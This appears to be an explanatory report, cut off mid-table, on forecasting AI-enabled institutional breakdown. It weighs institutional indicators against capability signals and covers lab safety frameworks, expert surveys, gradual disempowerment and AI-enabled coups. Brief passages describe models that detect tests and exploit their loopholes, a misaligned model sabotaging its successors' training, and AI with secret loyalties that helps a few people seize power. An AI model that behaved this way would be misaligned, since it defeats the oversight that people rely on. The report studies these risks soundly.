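# Structural indicators and actor-level signals in forecasting AI-enabled institutional breakdown

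## What is being forecast, and what are the two kinds of evidence?

Institutional breakdown occurs when an institution can no longer do its job or answer to those who oversee it. The institution may be a parliament, a court, a regulator or even a government database. A breakdown is AI-enabled when AI causes a substantial part of the damage, for instance by letting a few people do what used to take thousands, or by producing more paperwork than an agency can read. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly watched AI systems and the people who control them. They could also track features of the institutions, such as how many staff they have, what the law lets them inspect, and how many suppliers they could turn to. Political scientists and economists have used measures like these for decades to forecast civil wars, coups and banking crises, with mixed results.

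Forecasters first need to agree on what counts as institutional breakdown. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a similar problem with "loss of control" over AI, a related idea that is, if anything, less vague. Even the two definitions with the broadest consensus differ. The International AI Safety Report's definition suggests that humans have no clear path to regaining control, while the one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery. They argue that without a common definition, people will raise false alarms over small incidents and misjudge the real early warnings.

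### Three kinds of breakdown

A seizure of power is the easiest kind of institutional breakdown to assign a date to. On 26 November 2025, soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau and annulled the announcement of the election results (allAfrica, *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise*, 2026). A forecast made in January 2025 that the army would take power there within the year would have been correct, with little room for dispute. The general who became head of state promised elections and a return to civilian rule within twelve months. A forecast that this would happen could also have been scored, and it would have been wrong.

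Whether an event counts as a coup can depend on the definition. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's ruling junta for several hours in the capital, Niamey. allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to take power, while ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes a mutiny. John Mukum Mbaku, in allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), defines a coup as the ouster of an elected president or head of state, usually through force or the threat of it. By that definition there was no coup in Niger, because the junta survived. A definition that included attempts would probably count it. The forecaster has to choose the definition beforehand, because afterwards people will favor the one that makes their forecast correct. The same applies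 to forecasts of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

Slow loss of function or accountability doesn't happen on a single date. A court can lose its independence one appointment at a time. The most extreme case is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. To score a slow loss, the forecaster needs a regularly published measure and a threshold. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) sorts countries by Polity score, which rates regimes from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). It classes countries at 7 and above as mature democracies and those below 6 as autocracies or weak democracies. A forecaster could then predict that a given country, at 7 or more at the end of 2026, will be below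 6 at the end of 2031. Forecasters call the dated start of a breakdown its onset. Here the onset is the year the score falls below 6, which is partly a convention because the decay will have begun earlier. The forecaster should also name a fallback measure in case nobody publishes the score in 2031.

An institution can fail under overload without anyone intending harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database of software flaws. Its analysts used to aim to add details to every entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, to help security staff decide what to fix first. NIST dropped that goal on 15 April 2026. It now analyses only flaws that meet certain criteria and lists the rest as "lowest priority". Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's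 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on the day of the change that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

The database still exists, so a rule that counts only its closure would record no breakdown. A rule such as "the agency formally drops a duty because of volume" would record one, with a date. Determining whether AI caused the flood requires separate evidence, but people now expect AI to cause floods of this kind. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives AI agents overwhelming public submission systems as an example of a harm that developers and institutions should prepare for together.

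### Structural indicators and actor-level signals

A structural indicator measures a lasting condition of an institution or system, such as its staffing, its legal powers or its dependence on one supplier. For example, the number of analysts at NIST's database is a structural indicator. An actor-level signal is evidence about what a particular person, group, organisation or AI system can do, intends to do or is doing. Examples include a test showing that a new model can break into a bank's network and a general moving troops towards the capital.

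Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offer a test for telling structure from agency. The cause of a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Their best example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project, and anyone else in their jobs would have faced the same pressure.

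The test works less well for a dominant firm. Suppose one company supplies 80% of the AI that a country's ministries run on. This is a structural fact, since the ministries have nowhere else to go, but it is also a fact about the company, because a forecaster can infer from it what the company could do to the government. The risk might fall a great deal if the company changed its behaviour, which makes it look like an actor. But the ministries would still depend on the company if it only replaced its chief executive, which makes it look like a structure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a similar case from February 2021, when the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service from the country,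 before the sides reached an agreement. Google's threat was an actor-level signal, but it had force because of Google's position in the market, which is structural.

It helps to classify each observation about a company rather than the company itself, so the market share is structural evidence and the threat is an actor-level signal. The two kinds still overlap, because the market share is also evidence of what the company can do, and a forecaster who enters it under both headings counts it twice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) deliberately combines the two kinds of evidence in indicators of how much large companies contribute to a whole society's resilience.

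### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk in a way that gives both kinds of evidence a place. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the division to existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. A hazard is an external source of peril. A vulnerability is a weakness inside human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes them likelier to succumb. Exposure is the interface where the hazard meets the weakness. Their example is an earthquake, which is a risk only if the buildings or institutions would give way in a quake of that size (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). They write the relation as:

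Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

This formula is not meant for calculation. Liu and colleagues note that it is not a mathematically valid equation, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which uses the same formula, explains that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". How much harm one factor does depends on the other two. A driver can lower the risk of a crash by slowing down (hazard), choosing safer roads (exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (vulnerability). *X-Risk Analysis* also suggests dividing the product by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. This is sensible, but the ability to cope is hard to separate from vulnerability in practice. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues propose country-level indicators for AI risk in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), and acknowledge that their measures of the two may overlap.

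For NIST's database, the hazard was the surge of reports, the vulnerability was that analysts' hours did not grow to match, and the exposure was the commitment to analyse every report. NIST reduced the exposure by dropping that commitment, which relieved the staff but left some reports unanalysed.

Actor-level signals mostly inform the hazard term, and structural indicators mostly inform vulnerability. Exposure involves both kinds of evidence. Stix and colleagues, for instance, want institutions to watch the permissions and resources they give to AI systems. When a ministry lets an AI agent make payments, that begins as an actor's decision but a year later is part of the ministry's structure.

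Liu and colleagues use this to argue that a small shock can cause a catastrophe if the system it hits is weak enough, hence the "boring" in their title. They sort the weaknesses partly by origin. Some come from omission, such as the lack of effective global institutions for crises. Others come from negligence, such as bureaucratic incentives that block coordination on a known danger. A few are deliberate, as when intelligence services keep quiet about flaws in critical software. The origin matters to a forecaster because pointing out a deliberate weakness will not make it go away.

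A focus on vulnerability has two limits. First, vulnerability is always to a particular hazard, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* makes the parallel point about resilience. Extra analysts, for example, would protect an agency from overload but do very little against a coup. Second, Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is one of these hazards.

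### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

In an invented example, a researcher follows 100 institutions for ten years, which makes 1,000 institution-years. Twenty of these end in breakdown. A model flags 200 institution-years as dangerous, including 15 of the 20 that end in breakdown.

| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 185 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 795 | 800 |
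| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of actual events that the model flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event followed, here 15 of 200, or 7.5%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 7.5 ÷ 2 = 3.75. The 200 institution-years the model flagged included 15 breakdowns, 3.75 times the four expected if 200 were picked at random.

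Whether this model looks good depends on the measure. It caught three quarters of the breakdowns, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is no help here, because the model gets 810 of 1,000 right and a model that never flags anything gets 980. The flags are well worth having for an oversight body with the money to inspect 200 institutions, but they are nowhere near strong enough to justify suspending a government.

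Precision is even lower when breakdowns are rarer. Suppose there were only 20 in 10,000, a tenth as many, and the model flagged the same proportions of breakdowns and quiet years as before. It would catch 15 of the 20 but raise about 1,884 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 0.8%, while lift would barely change. Because catastrophes are rare, forecasts of them normally have low precision. The model of the Political Instability Task Force, a US-funded project on state failure, had the same problem.

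Most models give each case a score, and the researcher chooses the score at which a case is flagged. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, without needing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the model produced only flags, and ties counted as half, it would rank the equivalent of 15,300 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.78. AUC does not take the base rate into account, so a model can have a good AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

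Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the event it concerns. Even an accurate warning on 25 November 2025 would have been of little use to Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission. A warning two years before NIST's announcement might have left time to hire analysts. Forecasts are usually less accurate at longer lead times, so two models are comparable only when their lead times are the same.

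An out-of-sample test checks a model on cases that nobody used to build it. Without one, a model may simply have memorised the past. For forecasting, the fairest test uses earlier cases to build the model and later ones to score it, such as building on cases up to 2015 and scoring on 2016 to 2025. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why such tests matter. It seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases, a sensitivity of about 33%, and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to a passage that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes from its opponents.

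### Does the danger lie in the capability or in the setting?

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes that passage to disagree with it. Writing in 2025, the group expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that present judgements about what it cannot do would no longer apply. It argues that careful institutions would do little to slow this, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace and a lab with superintelligent AI could use it to remove obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, an agency's current staffing matters little, and forecasters should watch what the leading systems can do and who controls them.

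*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that the harm a model can do depends on the setting in which it is used. A model that writes a phishing email has written an ordinary email, because the malicious content is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. Whether the email does harm depends on downstream defences such as email scanners, so the same capability can succeed against one office and fail against another. The argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents, and the paper acknowledges that some outputs, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any setting. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements in either direction, since some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. The setting may matter more for market power. *Prioritization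 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes much of the persistence of some risks to factors such as economies of scale in computing, and concludes that safeguards inside a model cannot fix those factors.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accommodates both positions by defining a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), which is AI capability at time t minus the capacity to control it. An institution can improve every year and still fall behind. If AI capability climbs steeply enough, it far exceeds the capacity for control, and AI Futures Project is right about what to watch. If the two stay comparable, differences between institutions determine who is harmed.

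There is also a statistical reason to use both kinds of evidence. Many institutions face much the same AI models in any one year, so AI capability alone can help explain why breakdowns become more common over time, but not why one agency fails and another does not. That difference must come from something that varies between agencies, such as their condition or the intentions of the people around them.

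The trade in surveillance technology offers a real but limited comparison. Beraja and colleagues collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and those imports coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. The researchers found no erosion of electoral institutions when mature democracies bought Chinese systems. This difference is what the setting side would predict, but it is a correlation. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, without the cameras causing the courts' decline. AI Futures Project is also worried about AI that gets around institutions on its own initiative, which facial recognition could not do.

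## What do AI risk forecasts track now, and what could they miss?

As of late 2026, most forecasts of AI catastrophe start from what AI systems can do. Developers test their models for a few dangerous abilities and plan stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Forecasters extend trends in capability, and researchers ask experts for probabilities. Nearly all of this is evidence about the hazard, with little about the condition of the institutions that would have to withstand it.

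### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes in advance an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

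Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It gives significant help to people with basic technical training |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
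| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |

Doubling the pace of progress is a harder test than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

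The threshold for misaligned AI differs from the other thresholds because part of it describes the organisation that uses the model. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later inside governments. Model tests alone could not show whether a ministry had reached the threshold. Assessors would also need structural indicators, namely what the ministry lets its AI agents access and who checks their work.

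OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now handles that risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A forecaster who worries about elections will therefore find a relevant threshold at one company but not the other, for reasons that have little to do with how much danger elections are in.

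OpenAI's list may soon change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on the way. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early results from its model Astra had underscored the growing risks. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

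Thresholds suit forecasters because a company announces on a particular day that a model has crossed one. But the company also writes the threshold and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) dates version 3.0 of its policy to 24 February 2026, and the July text was already the fourth revision after that. The May revision changed the definition of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so anyone who made a forecast about that threshold in March saw its definition change within three months.

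Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is partly a matter of opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's policy now rests on a structural argument. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now reasons that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. One remaining promise is to delay a highly capable model until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The same test result could therefore stop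 development or not, depending on how close the competitors are. Forecasting what Anthropic will do requires a measure of the competition as well as the model's test scores.

### From test scores to a real laboratory

Thresholds depend on reliable tests, without which a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

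Test results can also be wrong in the other direction, showing an ability that makes little difference in practice. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers run "uplift" studies to measure how much more people can do with AI than without it. The difference can be large for tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study with eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

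*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a physical laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

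Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI users did better on some parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

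The trial had only nine successes in all and could easily have missed a real effect; the researchers calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make real attempts harder. It also used models that are well over a year old, and people have had time to get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

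Before the trial's results were in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both forecasts were far too high. The forecasters may still be right that AI roughly doubles the success rate, since the trial's nine successes are too few to rule that out.

The trial measured the hazard with almost no defences in place. Participants had an equipped laboratory and no one tried to stop them, yet most didn't finish because they lacked manual skill or didn't know what to ask. Outside the trial, suppliers might also refuse an order and police might notice, but the trial didn't test how well these defences work. The results show that forecasters can't predict the outcome from capability alone, but not that institutions explain the difference.

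Laboratory trials are slow, and some releases rest on much thinner evidence. Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, by having a small number of novices write plans on paper (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026). Nobody tried the plans out. The results included one significant outlier, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A sample this small and noisy could miss a benefit, so it can't establish that there is none. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

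### Trends and expert forecasts

Forecasters who extend capability trends rely on figures that quickly go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Seven months later, OpenAI described a model that could break into well-protected systems by itself. The trend helps forecasters guess when AI will gain an ability, but not which agency will cope with it.

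Expert surveys can cover both. A recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries that researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of answers and the reasons others gave, and may then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

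These were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

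Two of the five, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, are largely structural, so AI risk experts do not think only about capabilities. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

"Catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An expert who gave power centralisation 18% may have had any of these outcomes in mind. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths. The different definitions explain part of the gap, and the choice of respondents may explain some of it too. The survey drew on specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and its organisers acknowledge that domain experts often put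 higher odds on extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

The survey's sector ratings are its most relevant part for institutional breakdown. Experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, and ranked information, finance and national security highest across most risks. They considered information most vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, finance to fraud and failures of AI systems, and national security to dangerous capabilities and attacks. They rated health care 4 for privacy, discrimination and overreliance, and hotels, restaurants and farms mostly 2 or 3. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's summary page, lists courts, police and elected offices under a separate sector, public administration, which was not in the top three.

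In that ranking, a sector can come out as vulnerable partly because it uses a lot of AI. The survey defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity, and exposure as how far an organisation's people and operations interact with or depend on AI. A regulator with three inspectors and no AI might score low, although it would be the first to be overwhelmed by AI-written complaints. Each rating also covers a whole sector, so it doesn't distinguish a well-run central bank from a badly run one, and the ratings don't change from year to year. They are useful for deciding where to look, but a forecaster would still have to collect the indicators.

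### Accidents, misuse and structure

The case for looking at structure begins with the usual division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who proposed the test for structural causes, pointed out in 2019 that both labels direct attention to whoever or whatever acted last, so the remedy is to fix the system or stop the person.

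Some harms have no such last actor worth stopping. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the old argument that railways helped cause the First World War by speeding up mobilisation and tying each power's timetable to its rivals', which made waiting dangerous. Someone assessing locomotive safety in 1913 would have found nothing wrong, because the trains worked properly and moving troops was a normal use of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how AI could change the incentives around it in the same way, and how existing incentives shape the AI that people build.

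In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They expect ordinary engineering practice to handle most mistakes. They argue that structural risks are a much bigger category, that each tends to need its own remedy, and that a developer can do less about them because the remedies often involve new norms or institutions.

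This is a sensible way to decide what a technical laboratory should work on. But it doesn't show that structural risks are unlikely, and forecasters still have to consider risks that are hard to fix. The claim that structural risks need bespoke remedies is more troubling for forecasting. If every structural risk works differently, there may be no common set of indicators that warns of all of them.

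### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how a structural catastrophe could happen without anyone seizing power. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In its scenario, AI becomes better or cheaper than people at one role after another. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but together the replacements reduce the influence people had because they were needed.

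The losses also spread from one system to another. A company that earns its money with few workers can spend some of it lobbying for rules that suit it. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, citizens may find it harder to notice what is happening or to organise against it. In this account, anyone who studies only the labour market, or only elections, will underestimate the danger, because weakness in one worsens the other.

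*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the political end point as an effective AI-run state with no working means of democratic participation. In such a state, permits would arrive faster and hospitals might run better, so indicators of government performance would improve even as accountability declined. Institutional breakdown includes the loss of either performance or accountability, so each would need its own measure.

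Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, summarises the argument to attack it. He objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that nobody in them strikes, founds a party, boycotts a product or passes a law that works. He finds this implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies, and thinks it comes from extending current trends while assuming that attitudes won't change. People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects AI futures to branch, reverse or change suddenly. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists.

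The objection counts against forecasts of gradual disempowerment. Any forecast that extends today's automation trends for twenty years should allow for people fighting back. But the objection doesn't make breakdown less likely overall. A violent conflict over AI could wreck institutions faster than disempowerment would, and Jedlička himself thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from such reactions. Forecasters would also have to track protest, party platforms and public beliefs about AI. Jedlička offers no probabilities for any of the branches, and it's hard to see how he could.

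### Harm from AI that works as intended

Kulveit and colleagues look decades ahead, or at least to much more capable systems. Other writers think that existing AI is already weakening institutions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes an institution as a loop that takes in demands from the public, processes them into decisions, and reports back in a form that people can understand and contest. AI can damage each stage by flooding the institution with demands, making its decisions opaque, or making the results too hard to challenge.

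In one clear example, a public consultation checks identities strictly, so every comment comes from a real person, but everyone now uses AI to write theirs. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the subject, but it no longer shows this. They therefore misread what the public wants, even though no comment is fraudulent or harmful and a safety test of the model would find no problem.

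Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven such failures and argue that some, including overloaded agencies, would persist no matter how well developers aligned their models, because cost and scale cause them. Besides tests of models, they call for tests of whole systems, including simulations of institutions under stress. They concede that participation was unequal before AI and that cheaper communication might make new and better institutions possible.

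*How AI Destroys Institutions* (forthcoming, 2026), by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, goes much further, calling AI "a death sentence" for civic institutions such as universities, courts and the press. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI harms institutions in three ways. It undermines expertise, because people who hand their thinking to a machine don't acquire the knowledge that an institution passes from one generation to the next. It removes the moments in a decision when someone could reflect, object or change course. It also isolates people, who then lose the habit of dealing with others under shared rules. All three can happen even when the AI gives good answers, since a junior lawyer who gets a correct memo from a model doesn't learn to write one.

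Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied with the question "compared to what?" Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they are supposed to work, he argues, and not as they do. Someone who can't afford a lawyer must choose between flawed help from AI and no help. Perlman would weigh the costs and benefits of each use separately. (He disclosed that Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text" of his reply, which Hartzog and Silbey could enter as evidence for their side.)

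Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point. His own doubt is that trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were already falling, and AI may be accelerating the decline. He cites the *New York Times* in 2020, where reporters pressed for a say over the opinion pages, which he thinks were none of their business, and the publisher gave in.

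If an institution was losing expertise at a steady rate before 2023 and has continued to lose it at the same rate, AI explains none of the loss. To attribute any of the loss to AI, forecasters would need measurements from before the institution adopted it, and preferably a comparison with a similar institution that adopted it later. Hartzog and Silbey provide neither. Their paper is a warning based on a plausible mechanism, but that mechanism suggests things forecasters could count, such as how many junior staff an agency still trains or how often anyone overrules the AI.

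### AI-enabled coups

The argument about AI-enabled coups depends on both structural and actor-level evidence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that seizing and holding power has always required many people's cooperation. If enough soldiers and officials refuse to do their jobs, the attempt fails. AI that could do those jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. The danger could come from a head of state, a military commander or the leadership of an AI company.

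"AI-Enabled Coups" names three risk factors: AI systems may be loyal to a particular leader rather than to the law, they may have secret loyalties that those who deploy them don't know about, or a few people may have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Each factor needs an actor who could exploit it, but each also describes a missing check. Secret loyalties, for instance, are more dangerous where no outsider has the access or skill to audit the system, and exclusive access depends on whether anyone else has a right to use the same capabilities.

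Capability thresholds cover part of this. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations for automated research include controls strong enough to restrain a company's own staff, including its chief executive. That is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want. But the recommendation applies only once a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

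Forecasters have reason to track constitutional checks now, even though the risk still depends on AI capability and no one can replace an army with today's chatbots. A company can release a new model within months, whereas a legislature may need years to create and staff an audit body. By the time capability tests showed a danger, it would mostly be too late to change the checks.

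## How well have structural models forecast political instability?

Political scientists have forecast instability from structural indicators since the mid-1990s. The best-known model comes from the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes how the model uses four facts about a country to forecast civil war or the collapse of a democracy two years ahead, and reports an accuracy of over 80%. In a later re-test, the model did relatively poorly on more recent years.

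### What counts as instability

The Task Force counts fighting that involves the state as a civil war if it kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, and dates the onset to the first year with 100 deaths. It also counts genocides, political mass killings and "adverse regime changes". Most adverse regime changes are sharp moves from democracy towards autocracy, defined as a fall of six or more points on the Polity scale within three years. The category also includes collapses of central government (Somalia in the early 1990s), radical revolutions (Iran in 1979) and contested break-ups of federations (Yugoslavia in 1991). The Task Force treats events that overlap or are less than five years apart as one episode, dated from the first event.

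Adverse regime change comes closest to institutional breakdown. It includes a coup against an elected government but can exclude slow erosion. A country that lost one Polity point a year would fall from 10, the most democratic score, to −2 in twelve years without losing six points within any three years. An agency overwhelmed by paperwork doesn't count. The model's record is therefore direct evidence about sudden failures of whole states, but only a rough guide to slower or smaller breakdowns.

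Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9%. They dropped cases without reliable data from two years before onset, mostly in newly independent countries, leaving 117 onsets for the analysis.

### How the model works

The team compared each onset with similar countries that stayed stable, much as medical researchers study a rare disease by comparing patients with healthy people. For a civil war that began in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, the team used the country's data from 1967 to give the two-year lead time. They compared it with 1967 data from three randomly chosen countries in the region that were stable from 1965 to 1971. The 117 onsets therefore had 351 stable controls. Because each control came from the same region and year as its onset, the model's accuracy couldn't come simply from regional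 differences, such as Africa having more wars than Europe. The team drew three separate sets of controls, and the results barely changed.

The seven-year stability rule made the comparison easier than real forecasting because it excluded some countries that a forecaster would have to assess. In the 1969 example, a neighbour that collapsed in 1970 could not serve as a control, although in 1967 it may have looked almost the same as the country that collapsed in 1969.

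These are the four indicators, with the regime categories shown separately:

| Indicator | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 (13.5–101) |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16.0) |
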